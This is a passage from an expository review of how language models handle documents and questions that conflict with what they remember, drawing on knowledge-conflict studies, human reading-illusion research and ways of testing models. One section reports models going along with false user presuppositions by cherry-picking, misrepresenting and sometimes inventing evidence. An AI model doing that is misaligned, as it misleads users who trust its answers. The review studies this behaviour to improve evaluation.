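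They therefore had ChatGPT write passages from scratch. First, they asked each model a question with no document and had it write a short passage supporting its answer. They then chose a rival answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting that one. A separate program checked that each passage supported its intended answer. Finally, they showed each model its own passage and dropped the question if the model's answer changed, since that suggested its first answer wasn't firm. On simple factual questions, the answer changed in 2% to 17% of cases, depending on the model.

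The same models that had kept their remembered answers when given word-swapped passages mostly followed the newly written ones. Given two passages that contradicted its remembered answer and none that supported it, ChatGPT gave the passages' answer rather than the remembered one 96% of the time on simple factual questions. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 84% to 98% on these questions and from 55% to 97% on yes/no questions that required several steps of reasoning. The researchers examined 50 cases in which a model had kept its remembered answer and attributed 34 of them to ambiguous passages, suggestive questions or common-sense facts that are hard to contradict.

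Part of that 96% comes from cases where the model accepted a correction rather than a falsehood. Before any filtering, ChatGPT's remembered answers to these questions were wrong about as often as they were right. When a remembered answer was wrong, the contradicting passage contained the truth.

The usual explanation for the difference between the 2021 and 2023 results is that models are more likely to adopt an answer from a coherent passage than from one with a word swapped. Xie and colleagues found good evidence for this by giving the same models both kinds of passage. But the coherent passages also contained arguments for their answers. One described the town of Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited an official government website. The two studies also differ in that T5 had been trained on many of the questions and could generate any answer, whereas the later models chose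 between the document answer, the remembered answer and "uncertain".

### A single contradicting sentence

Jeripity Venkata tested newer models with something much blunter than a written passage. The only evidence was a sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", followed by a question about who directed the film. (It was Gus Trikonis.) There were 450 such questions, and each model answered them under several conditions. In one, the model first gave its own answer, and then read that a new source disagreed and saw the contradicting sentence. A smaller experiment with 100 questions told the model which source to use. The table shows how often each model followed the sentence:

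| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |

The instruction had by far the largest effect. When told to use only the document, GPT-5.5 answered according to the sentence that contradicted its memory every time. When told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, it did so 6% of the time. The sentence was the same in both conditions, so an answer from memory is poor evidence that the model failed to read the text.

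Committing to an answer first also made most of the models more resistant. Merely reminding GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer in the same message did not, and it still followed the sentence 98% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the model must have given the answer itself in an earlier turn. This may be right, but only the two-turn version announced that a new source disagreed, and that announcement may have caused some of the added resistance. DeepSeek's 53% should also be interpreted cautiously, because about a quarter of its replies in this condition gave neither answer.

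Models that had committed to an answer kept it more often when the subject was well known. Claude followed the sentence 95% of the time for the most obscure third of the subjects and 72% of the time for the best-known third, and the difference was nearly the same for GPT-5.5. An evaluator who tests only obscure subjects will therefore find that models follow the sentence more often than an evaluator who tests famous ones.

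Llama was the only model that resisted the lone sentence with any frequency. In most of those cases it had memorized the right answer, but in some the sentence was absurd, such as one that made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Longpre and colleagues found something similar with deliberately nonsensical replacements. When they replaced a number or date with a name, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Such items test both reading and judging plausibility, since a model may pass by reading the document or fail by rejecting it as implausible.

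These results complicate the explanation based on coherence. A bare sentence about David Nutter gives no reasons or supporting detail, and the leading models still accepted it almost every time. But it also contains nothing that points to Gus Trikonis. Leftover clues like the Washington Monument may have made the word-swapped passages unconvincing, and a passage without such clues may need no further support. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the coherence of the text and acknowledges that this part of the argument relies on the older studies.

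### Several documents, or none with the answer

Retrieval systems often return several documents, which may disagree. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 two passages that contradicted its remembered answer, it kept that answer 9% of the time. When one passage supported the answer and the other contradicted it, GPT-4 kept the answer 65% of the time, which the researchers call confirmation bias.

A further test on ChatGPT shows the bias more clearly. When given one full passage that contradicted its memory and one that agreed with it, ChatGPT chose the contradicting passage 57% of the time. When the researchers cut that passage down to the bare answer, the figure fell to 19%. Cutting down the agreeing passage made almost no difference. ChatGPT seems to have needed evidence to accept an answer that contradicted its memory, but hardly any to keep the answer it remembered. This also shows why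 results from a lone sentence don't carry over to a set of documents, where a bare claim may appear alongside a fuller one.

When two documents disagree and nothing favours either, a careful reader should point out the disagreement. The models could choose "uncertain", but on the simple factual questions ChatGPT did so in only 0.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 5.3%. The memorisation ratio excludes "uncertain" replies, so models get no credit for the best answer.

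*FaithEval*, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues published in 2024, tests for this directly. *Thomson* (2026) describes two of its parts. The first has 1,500 items with documents that contradict each other, and the model must report the conflict. The second has 2,400 items with a relevant document that lacks a detail needed to answer the question. For example, a document gives the number of people who drove to work alone in 2009 but gives the number who shared a car only for 2015. Asked which group was larger in 2009, the model should answer "unknown".

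FaithEval also has a counterfactual part, in which the passages contradict established facts and the model should follow them anyway. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists scores for 17 models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.2%, below much smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 68.5%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 55.2%. The paper suggests that larger models rely more on memory, as Longpre and colleagues found for T5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception, with 73.9%.

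The large difference between these scores and the 98% that GPT-5.5 achieved with a single sentence doesn't measure how much models have improved since 2024, because the two tests use different questions and texts. Current models may do much better on FaithEval than these models did.

A model given many documents may still answer from memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested models that read many passages at once. When the researchers altered every passage, the models still had memorisation ratios of 2% to 15%. When they altered only some, the models favoured the original answer.

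### From one sentence to a long document

A model can follow a sentence that contradicts what it remembers without reading closely. Llama 2 7B, one of the models that Xie and colleagues tested, followed contradicting passages 97% of the time on the simple factual questions. But when they gave it a single passage unrelated to the question, it took an answer from that passage 92% of the time, so it seems to have been copying from whatever text it had. ChatGPT, by contrast, replied "uncertain" to 72% of the same kind of item. A test of document use should therefore include some documents that don't answer the question, to identify models that copy from any text they are given.

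A lone contradicting sentence, like a distorted question, leaves the model nothing to search for. The sentence also states the answer in nearly the same words as the question. Hagström and colleagues found in 2025 that artificial conflicts exaggerate what happens with real retrieved documents. Jeripity Venkata reports that assertive wording made models more likely to follow a text in the controlled tests of *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, but Hagström and colleagues found almost no correlation between assertive wording and the use of real documents.

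An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by choosing a text that can legitimately differ from what the model remembers, such as a chess club's own rules. Under the usual rules, the game is a draw by stalemate if the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. The evaluator could write a 20-page rule booklet for an invented club, with the stalemate rule somewhere in the middle, and prepare three versions of it. The question describes a position in which Black is to move, is not in check and has no legal move. The model has to give the result according to the booklet alone.

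| What the booklet says about stalemate | Good reply |
|---|---|
| The game is a draw. | a draw |
| The player who causes it wins. | White wins |
| Nothing | the booklet doesn't say |

A model that answers "a draw" to all three versions is answering from the rule it remembers. If it gets the first two right and answers "a draw" to the third, it uses the booklet's rule when there is one but fills a gap from memory. The booklet must not say that the standard rules apply to anything it leaves out, because "a draw" would then be a good answer to the third version.

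A closed-book check can confirm that the model knows the usual rule. The club's rule isn't false, so the model has less reason to correct it than to correct a claim that London is the capital of Poland. The model might still treat the rule as a misprint. A later section describes ways to tell whether a model overlooked a statement or rejected it.

The evaluator can also give the model the club's unusual rule by itself, directly before the question. If the model then answers "White wins" but answers "a draw" when the same rule is on page 11 of the booklet, something about the longer document is keeping the rule from affecting the answer, since the model accepted the rule when it appeared alone.

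## What makes readers and models miss more or less

A rule on page 11 of a booklet has more text around it than the same rule on its own, is further from the question, and may be less prominent in its sentence. To find out which of these differences stops a model from using the rule, an evaluator has to vary them one at a time. Experiments on people suggest which factors to vary, although a factor's effect may be weaker in models or have a different cause.

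### Closeness in meaning and fit with the passage

The best-supported factor is how close the wrong word is to the right one. On Hannon and Daneman's questions, a closer wrong word lowered people's detection rate by about 12 percentage points, and ChatGPT's by only four.

A wrong word can also escape notice because it suits the passage as a whole. Anthony Sanford and colleagues (2011) recorded brain activity while people read sentences containing a wrong word. When a record shop needed to sell more "letters", the word set off the N400, a brain response to words that fit their context badly. When a court gave the "victim" a ten-year sentence, the word did not set off an N400, presumably because readers expect a victim in a trial. It produced only a later response, at around 800 milliseconds. Newman and colleagues (2012) found something similar with grammar. People made more mistakes over "The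 bellman serve the traveler", where the words belong together, than over "The boy find the mayor".

An evaluator should control how well the wrong word fits the document, as well as how close it is to the right word. Suppose a lease makes the landlord insure the building. The question "Why does the tenant have to insure the building?" contains a wrong word that belongs in any lease. "Why does the neighbour have to insure the building?" should be easier to reject, because "neighbour" doesn't fit a lease as well.

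### Focus and presupposition

Bredart and Modolo (1988) asked people to judge whether statements were true. According to *Hungarian Structural Focus*, people noticed a wrong name more often when it was in focus, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark". Lowder and Gordon (2015), in *Focus Takes Time*, cite other studies in which focus helped people remember words and detect false information. Erickson and Mattson's true-or-false statements, which roughly halved the illusion, also moved the name to the front. But people were now judging truth instead of answering a question, so focus may explain only part of the drop.

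Focus seems to matter most for slight errors. In the cider experiment, it helped people notice when "cider" changed to "beer" but made no difference when it changed to "music". *Information Structure Influences Depth of Syntactic Processing* reports a similar limit for grammar. Mistakes in number produced the P600, a brain response associated with grammatical difficulty, only when the word was in focus, while more blatant mistakes in phrase structure produced it either way. A test that varies focus therefore needs subtle errors, because the model may catch all the blatant ones whether or not they are in focus.

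Presupposition, in which a sentence takes something for granted, tends to have the opposite effect. In Barton and Sanford's air-crash scenario, people objected far less often to burying the injured than to burying the survivors. "Survivor" means someone who is still alive, while "injured" only presupposes that the person is alive. Readers may check a word's main meaning and pay less attention to what it presupposes. But burying the injured is also a little less absurd, because an injured person may have died since the crash.

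A text that takes something for granted can even help readers notice contradictions. In a study by Glenberg and colleagues, students caught more contradictions when the text treated the contradictory information as already known, apparently because phrases like "this stability" sent them back to an earlier sentence. By contrast, the word "injured" gives readers no reason to look for anything. These results are compatible if detection depends on whether the wording makes readers check an earlier statement.

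To vary focus and presupposition with the pump that failed in March, an evaluator could ask three questions:

- Was it in May that the pump failed?
- Did the pump fail in May because of a cracked seal?
- What caused the pump's failure in May?

The first question puts the wrong month in focus, and the last one takes it for granted. A careful reader would mention March when answering all three.

### How firmly a request assumes something false

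Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested six models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Most came from a game that encouraged players to write tricky claims based on Wikipedia. Each claim appeared in five requests, each of which assumed it more firmly than the last. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx stands east of the Nile.

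Another language model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or stayed neutral. Its judgments closely matched those of three people on a sample of about 400 replies. For a true claim, only agreement counted as correct, and for a false one only disagreement. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the six:

| What the user does | True claims correct, with reasoning | False claims correct, without reasoning | False claims correct, with reasoning |
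|---|---|---|---|
| asks whether the claim is true | 80% | 83% | 84% |
| has heard the claim and asks for more | 84% | 78% | 79% |
| calls it widely accepted and asks for evidence | 86% | 75% | 76% |
| mentions credible sources and asks for an article confirming it | 89% | 62% | 70% |
| demands a report confirming it | 91% | 45% | 59% |

Extended reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims on average, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded a report.

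Some of those failures don't come from the presupposition. With reasoning on, the models got 15% to 21% of false claims wrong even when the user asked neutrally, probably because they often didn't know the answer. The neutral request therefore works as a closed-book check, and an evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of the presupposition should exclude the claims a model gets wrong when asked neutrally.

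The last two requests also change the task, because they ask for a piece of writing. A model might write a one-sided article on request without believing it, though the article would still mislead a user who believed the claim. The first three requests all ask for information, so comparing them is cleaner. Between the first and the third, accuracy on false claims fell by 8 to 15 points in the models that reasoned, which is a real effect but much smaller than the drop in the headline figures.

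The table also shows that Gemini became more accurate on true claims as it became less accurate on false ones. It was agreeing more with whatever the user assumed. Reasoning can have the same effect. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the fourth kind of request from 64% to 87% for true claims but lowered it from 74% to 68% for false ones. An evaluator who used only false claims would conclude that reasoning had made the model worse at noticing errors, when it may only have made the model more likely to agree with the user.

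Sathyanathan and colleagues then read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim, and the reasoning behind them. In 57% of cases the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In 43% it selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts, and in about 12% it invented evidence, almost always when the user wanted an article or report. In many of these cases the model seems to have detected some sign of a problem but supported the claim anyway, which is different from missing the error. The researchers suspect that the models treated agreement as what the user wanted.

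None of these requests came with a document. To test whether a model uses the evidence it is given, an evaluator could include the maintenance report and vary how firmly the user assumes that the pump failed in May, from asking whether it did to demanding a summary of the May failure. Repeating the requests with March in place of May would show whether the model was checking the report or just agreeing with the user.

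### What the reader expects to be asked

People read differently depending on the questions they expect. Swets, Desmet and colleagues (2008), in *Underspecification of syntactic ambiguities*, gave 144 students sentences like the one about the maid and the princess. After every such sentence, one group answered a question about who had done the scratching, and another answered an easy question, such as whether anyone was humiliated. A third group got an easy question only occasionally. The first group spent an average of 586 milliseconds on the word "herself" or "himself", compared with 449 and 472 for the other two.

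Despite the extra time, the first group got about a quarter of the questions wrong even when the grammar settled who had done the scratching. They also took longer to answer when the sentence was ambiguous, which suggests that they had put off the decision until they were asked. Logačev argues in a doctoral thesis that this experiment doesn't establish that readers deliberately leave ambiguities open, and presents evidence from Turkish against the idea.

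Dwivedi (2013), in *Interpreting Quantifier Scope Ambiguity*, used pairs such as "Every kid climbed a tree. The tree was in the park." Most people take the first sentence to mean several trees, so the second should surprise them. Yet 80 readers who were not asked how many trees there were read the second sentence no more slowly than a version about "the trees". Another 48 readers, who had to say after each pair how many trees there were, spent longer on the last word of the singular version (607 milliseconds) than on that of the plural version (545).

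But they slowed down just as much when the first sentence had said "that tree", so the delay doesn't show that they were resolving the ambiguity. They also often answered wrongly. After "a tree" and then "The tree was in the park", only 47% correctly said there was one tree, whereas 83% answered correctly when the second sentence was about several trees. Expecting a question evidently changes how people read without ensuring that they understand.

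The task can also affect whether a reader goes back to correct an earlier interpretation. Gilbert and colleagues (2021) gave people sentences such as one about a man who "headed for the bank but he had a long way to swim". Reading this made the riverside meaning of "bank" come to mind more easily later only when people also had to judge whether another word was related to the sentence. When the swimming came before "bank", the effect appeared whether or not they made this judgement.

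The other items in a test can also affect how people process a sentence. Kharkwal and Stromswold (2014) had people check sentences such as "the triangle is following the circle" against short videos. The choice between "follow" and "lead" affected people's speed only when the test also included passive sentences, apparently because the mixture made people analyse every sentence more fully. A model might adapt to the mixture in this way if it gets all the items in one prompt, but it can't if it gets each item in a new session.

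For a language model, the closest equivalent to expecting a question is a prompt that puts the question before the document. Standard models process text from left to right, and their internal representation of a word can depend only on that word and the text before it. The question can therefore influence how the model represents the document only if it comes first.

An evaluator can therefore put the same question before the document in one version and after it in another. A third version could tell the model to expect questions about prices and then ask about a date. If the model does worse than it does without this notice, the false expectation has affected its answer. A warning about errors, which helped GPT-3-davinci-003 with distorted questions, tests something else because it tells the model what kind of problem to look for.

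### Length, memory load and position

Students in Glenberg and colleagues' study caught fewer contradictions when a text was two paragraphs longer. The evidence on whether memory explains such misses is mixed. Von der Malsburg and Vasishth (2013) found that Spanish readers with better working memory settled on one reading of an ambiguous sentence more often, and so had to correct themselves more often. Paape and colleagues (2020) tested German versions of the sentence about trivial head injuries and found that working memory made no difference to the illusion.

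A longer input can lower a model's accuracy even when the evidence is easy to find. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. They also asked two small open models to copy out the evidence and the question exactly. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B still copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without a mistake, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

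Models that could copy the evidence when asked might still have lost track of it while solving the problem, since these were separate tasks. Du and colleagues therefore made the filler less distracting, first by replacing the essays with blank spaces and then by blocking the models from attending to the filler at all, which left only the distance between the evidence and the question. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% at adding three numbers from a list, and from 86% to about 67% on school mathematics problems. Accuracy also fell, by up to 20 points, when the blank spaces came first and the evidence was right next to the question.

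In one of these failures, a problem stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 blank spaces in the prompt, a model worked out that x2 was 100, but then replied that it couldn't find x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

Larger models were less affected. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the mathematics problems, about 3 on coding and none on addition, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. These models are also old now, so the results are a reason to test whether length affects current models, but they can't be used to estimate how large the effect is.

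The wording of the question also matters. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that models can locate a distant passage by a word it shares with the question but struggle if the question only describes what the passage is about. When such passages were close to the question, the models found them 95% of the time. At distances of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, they found them between 0% and 16% of the time, even with a 70-billion-parameter model. The models tested were older open models, mostly small.

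This affects the test with the chess club's rule booklet. The question describes a position in which Black has no legal move but isn't in check, while the booklet probably calls this "stalemate". A model that answers "a draw" may have failed to connect the description with the word. The evaluator should therefore add a version of the question that uses "stalemate". If the model then gives the club's rule, it got the first version wrong because it didn't find the rule, not because it didn't accept it.

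To separate the effects of length and position, an evaluator can keep the evidence and question fixed and compare four prompts:

- the evidence and the question alone
- irrelevant text first, then the evidence and the question
- the evidence first, then the irrelevant text and the question
- the evidence in the middle of the irrelevant text, with the question at the end

Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which models had the most trouble with evidence near the middle of the input. If the irrelevant text mentions anything that could answer the question, the test will measure the effect of distraction as well as that of length.

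### Familiar subjects, difficult print and money

Cantor and Marsh (2017) found that expertise makes people less prone to the Moses illusion. Reading the facts shortly beforehand made little difference in Reder and Kusbit's experiment. Well-established knowledge may be easier to use than something a person has just read.

Familiarity can make a model do worse when a document contradicts what it remembers. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, models that had already given an answer kept it more often when the subject was well known. This is consistent with the human result, because strong knowledge helps a reader notice that a question is wrong and also makes a model less likely to accept a document that disagrees. Familiar subjects should therefore raise scores on tests of noticing wrong questions and lower them on tests of accepting contradictory documents. To measure familiarity, the evaluator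 can ask the closed-book question many times and see how often the model gives the same answer. An invented subject provides a baseline because the model has no memory of it.

Song and Schwarz, in *The Moses illusion*, found that people fell for distorted questions less often when the print was hard to read. They favour the explanation that readers first flag a possible mismatch and then inspect the question more carefully. Difficult print may make people quicker to suspect that something is wrong. Not every kind of difficulty helps, since the typos and missing words that Hsu and Kaiser tested seemed to distract people.

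Plain text carries no font information, so changing the font has no direct equivalent for a model that receives only text. Typos reach the model, but they change the text itself. A faint scan, given to a model that accepts images, would be closer, but the model might misread the letters, so the evaluator would first have to ask it to transcribe the passage.

Paying people to be careful has little effect. In their last two experiments, with 613 participants, Speckmann and Unkelbach offered some people 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and deducted the same amount for each wrong one. At the higher rate, a perfect score was worth €12. People accepted an average of 8.9 of the 20 distorted questions with no reward, 8.2 with the low reward and 7.8 with the high one. Those offered a reward chose "don't know" more often, which cost them nothing, but did not identify significantly more errors.

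An evaluator could state a similar scoring rule in the model's prompt, such as one that takes off a point for a wrong answer but nothing for "don't know". The evaluator would need to count detected errors separately from withheld answers, because the rule might increase only the number of withheld answers.

### Why the reasons may differ

Researchers in the good-enough tradition think that people take shortcuts to save effort. Swets and colleagues list working memory, attention and time among the resources that readers must ration, and Ferreira and Patson compare the shortcuts to the "fast and frugal" rules people use to make decisions. Saving effort explains why readers who expect easy questions hurry through ambiguous sentences. It is a less convincing explanation of the Moses illusion, because a chance to earn €12 barely helped people notice the error. Speckmann and Unkelbach favour an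 explanation based on partial matching that doesn't involve saving effort.

The explanation fits language models even less well. A standard transformer, the design behind most of them, puts every token of the input through the same series of layers. The computation needed to compare a token with earlier ones grows with the length of the text, but it is no smaller when the token is part of a familiar name. The model may still give the name too little weight, but it would have learned to do this in training, and doing it wouldn't save any computation.

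The same factor can make people and models fail for different reasons. Extra paragraphs gave Glenberg and colleagues' students more places to connect a sentence to the text without noticing the contradiction. Du and colleagues' models failed even when the filler was blank or blocked and so offered nothing to connect to. The researchers suspect that the models had too little practice in training with evidence at such distances. Similarly, people may accept a false presupposition because they assume the speaker knows the subject, while models may accept it because training rewarded agreement. A remedy for one may therefore not help the other. For example, another minute to think can help a person, but a pause before the prompt arrives makes no difference to a model.

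Extended reasoning comes closest to deeper processing, because it lets a model do more work on a harder question. It greatly improved GPT-5's answers to garden-path questions, but it raised accuracy on requests with presuppositions by only 2 to 11 points and made some models more likely to override the conditions of an altered puzzle. Psychologists usually use "depth of processing" to mean what readers do as they take in the words. A model reasons after it has taken in the prompt, so extended reasoning is more like a person thinking again before answering. People who did this in the experiment by Beucler and colleagues got more of the distorted questions right.

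Reasoning may also help in ways that have little to do with depth. Du and colleagues had Mistral 7B copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. With no filler, it rose only from 70.6% to 76.2%, so most of the benefit came from no longer having the long prompt in context. Similarly, Oskin found that when a question described something without naming it, a model could find the relevant distant passage if it named the thing first. For example, a model that writes "this is stalemate" in its reasoning then has the word it needs to find the rule.

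An evaluator can test these explanations by running the same items with no written reasoning, with an instruction only to copy out the relevant passage before answering, and with full reasoning. If copying helps as much as full reasoning, the benefit probably comes from having the evidence nearby rather than from reasoning about it more.

The table summarises the evidence on each factor. Where it says "unclear", the studies described here don't settle the matter.

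| Factor | Effect in people | Effect in models | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word close in meaning | about 12 points less detection | four points less in ChatGPT | strong for people, weak for models |
| Focus on the wrong word | more detection, mainly of slight errors | unclear | good for people |
| Presupposition | 17.5% object to burying the injured, 60% to burying survivors | 8 to 15 points less accuracy on false claims when the user asks for information | moderate for people, good for models, but without documents |
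| Expected question | slower reading, but still many wrong answers | unclear; a warning about errors helped an older model | good for people's reading times |
| Longer text | detection fell from 68% to 38% in one experiment | large losses in small models, smaller ones in GPT-4o | moderate for people, good for older models |
| Memory load | mixed | no direct equivalent | weak |
| Familiar subject | experts miss fewer errors | models hold on to remembered answers more | moderate, but from different tasks |
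| Difficult print | fewer errors missed | no equivalent in plain text | weak |
| Rewards | 8.9 errors accepted out of 20 without a reward, 7.8 with a high one | unclear | good for people |
| More time or reasoning | correct answers rose from 20% to 36% | usually helps, sometimes harms | moderate for people, good for models |

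## Finding out why an answer went wrong

Suppose page 11 of a chess club's rule booklet awards the game to a player who causes stalemate. A user gives a model the booklet, describes a game in which White has just caused stalemate, and asks how many points each player gets for the draw. The model replies that each gets half a point. The correct answer is that White won, but the reply doesn't show why the model got it wrong. At least six causes could produce the same reply, and they need different remedies. A better search system helps if page 11 never reached the model, but not if the model treated the rule as a misprint.

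| Cause | How it could happen here | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never received the evidence | a search system left out page 11 | inspect the text the model received, then add the missing page | the page was missing, and adding it corrects the answer |
| The model lacked knowledge it needed | it can't tell that the position is stalemate | ask about the position without the booklet | the model gets that wrong too |
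| The model didn't take in the detail | the rule got lost among 20 pages | ask directly for the booklet's stalemate rule | the model can't give it, but can when page 11 is all it has |
| The model took in the detail but didn't use it | it applied the usual rule | have it copy out the relevant rule before answering | it copies the rule correctly and still calls the game a draw |
| The model judged the detail a slip | it took the rule for a misprint | state that the club intends the rule as written | the answer changes |
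| The model noticed the problem but left it unsaid | it went along with the user's "draw" | ask how the game ended, without assuming a draw | the answer changes |

An evaluator can conclude that a model failed to use a detail only after ruling out other causes. A model that copies out the rule and still calls the game a draw might have taken the rule for a misprint, or it might be going along with the user.

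A control can also change more than the evaluator intends. Telling the model that the stalemate rule isn't a misprint also tells it that the booklet has a stalemate rule. The evaluator therefore needs a comparison prompt that mentions the rule without the assurance that it's correct. If both prompts correct the answer equally often, the model had probably overlooked the rule. If only the prompt with the assurance works, the model had probably treated the rule as a misprint.

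Each control should run several times, each time in a new session, and should also run on the version of the booklet in which stalemate is a draw. Without that version, a prompt that merely makes the model contradict users more often will appear to fix the problem.

### Evidence the model never received

The easiest check is to read the text the model was given. When a search system chooses the passages, the crucial one is often missing. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied contracts that give familiar words special meanings. In their retrieval experiments on contracts, the relevant definition was in only 29% to 44% of the sets of passages. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor has to report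 misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it. Nothing in the reporting clause shows that the word has a narrow meaning, so a model could read that clause perfectly and still be wrong about the contract.

Wu and Xiao first tested whether the models could follow a definition they had been given, using 1,244 items in which the prompt states a new meaning for a word. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. Inability to apply a definition is therefore an unlikely cause of error for the two GPT models but a serious possibility for DeepSeek.

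They then invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. When it wasn't given the definitions, an earlier DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, got 44% of questions wrong when a common word had a new meaning, 25% when the word was invented, and 15% when a word kept its usual meaning. The invented words were the rarest, yet they caused fewer errors than the redefined ones. This fits the idea that the model falls back on the usual meaning of a redefined word.

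Asking again did not reliably expose these errors. DeepSeek gave 229 wrong answers on the invented vocabularies, and in 93 of those cases it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. On the redefined words, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. An evaluator can't assume that a model's answers will vary, or that its stated confidence will drop, when something is missing.

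Adding the source's definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%. Adding a definition the model wrote from its own knowledge raised it only to 71%, fixing 86 errors but creating 79 new ones. This comparison is worth copying because it shows that the improvement came from the missing information, not from extra text about the word.

The results for real contracts are less clear. The contract definitions fixed 163 of GPT-5.6-terra's 320 errors but turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some of the questions may be flawed. A model drafted the questions and their answers, and when two other models checked 20 of the contract questions against the source, both supported the stored answer for only 13.

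A language model can answer wrongly more often with incomplete evidence than with none. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Google's Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with documents that lacked the necessary information. It declined to answer more often when it had no documents. Rashtchian and Juan call a context sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer. When prompted to judge sufficiency, Gemini 1.5 Pro was correct at least 93% of the time on 115 examples that human experts had labelled.

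An evaluator could use such a judge to set aside cases of missing evidence before studying how well a model reads. But in the trademark example, a judge given only the reporting clause might well rate it sufficient, because nothing in the clause points to a definition elsewhere. The evaluator therefore has to compare the passages with the whole document.

### What a second question can show

If the evidence was there, the next possibility is that the model lacked background knowledge it needed to apply the document. The closed-book check usually doesn't test this knowledge, because it asks for the fact that the document contradicts. In the chess example, the model also has to recognise the position as stalemate.

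Asking the model directly for the booklet's stalemate rule tests whether it can read the critical sentence. A right answer shows only that it can do so when asked about that sentence. The word "stalemate" in the question may help the model find the rule, and the model doesn't have to apply the rule to a game. The small models that Du and colleagues tested could copy evidence out of a long prompt and still fail to solve a problem with it. A wrong answer is more informative, because a model that can't report the rule when asked probably couldn't use it either.

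The direct question should go in a new session because a model that has just called the game a draw may keep that answer, as several models Jeripity Venkata tested did.

Another method is to ask the original question in different words. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, published by Hazel Kim and colleagues in October 2026, turns this into a formal test. The researchers write paraphrases that add no hints, and also vary the instructions and the decoding settings, which control how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. They then label the original question according to all the replies:

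| Label | Original question | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| not a hallucination | right answer | not needed |
| semantic illusion | wrong answer or expressed doubt | at least one right answer |
| expressed uncertainty | no right answer | no right answer, but the model expresses doubt at least once in the whole set |
| confabulation | wrong answer | only wrong answers, with no expression of doubt |

The idea is that one right answer shows the model can access the knowledge, while errors on every rewording suggest that the knowledge is absent or out of reach. Kim and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using factual questions without documents. They had 30 paraphrases of each question and found that about ten were enough. Labels based on ten agreed with labels based on all 30 at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

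A stable label can still be wrong. Adding variants can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, because the rule is lenient and requires only one right answer for the illusion label. On a typical question with that label, Gemma answered only about 17% of the 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama about 13%. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, especially on questions with few plausible answers, so an evaluator should report how often the variants succeeded as well as the label.

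The instructions also affect what kinds of errors models make. When the instructions were only to answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When the instructions included the option to say "I don't know", 4% were confabulations and 32% were expressions of uncertainty. Most of the apparent confabulations came from models that would express uncertainty if the instructions allowed it.

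The labels do predict which errors are easier to fix. Seven existing methods that rely on uncertainty estimates corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, compared with 3.9% of the confabulations.

Kim and colleagues use "semantic illusion" much more broadly than psychologists do. Their definition covers any error that rephrasing, a new instruction or a different decoding setting can fix, whether or not the question contains a wrong word. A model that gets a capital city wrong once and right on the next attempt has a semantic illusion by this definition, although nothing in the question misled it. They gave this label to more than 60% of errors, but that figure doesn't measure how often models overlook a wrong word in a question, such as "Moses" in place of "Noah".

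Documents complicate the test further. The repeated errors in Wu and Xiao's study could look like confabulations, but supplying the definition fixed most of the errors on the invented vocabularies. Paraphrases must also keep whatever makes the original question misleading. "What score does each player receive for this draw?" still assumes a draw, but "What score does each player receive?" drops that assumption. If only the second wording produces the right answer, the assumption caused the error.

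### Correcting what looks like a slip

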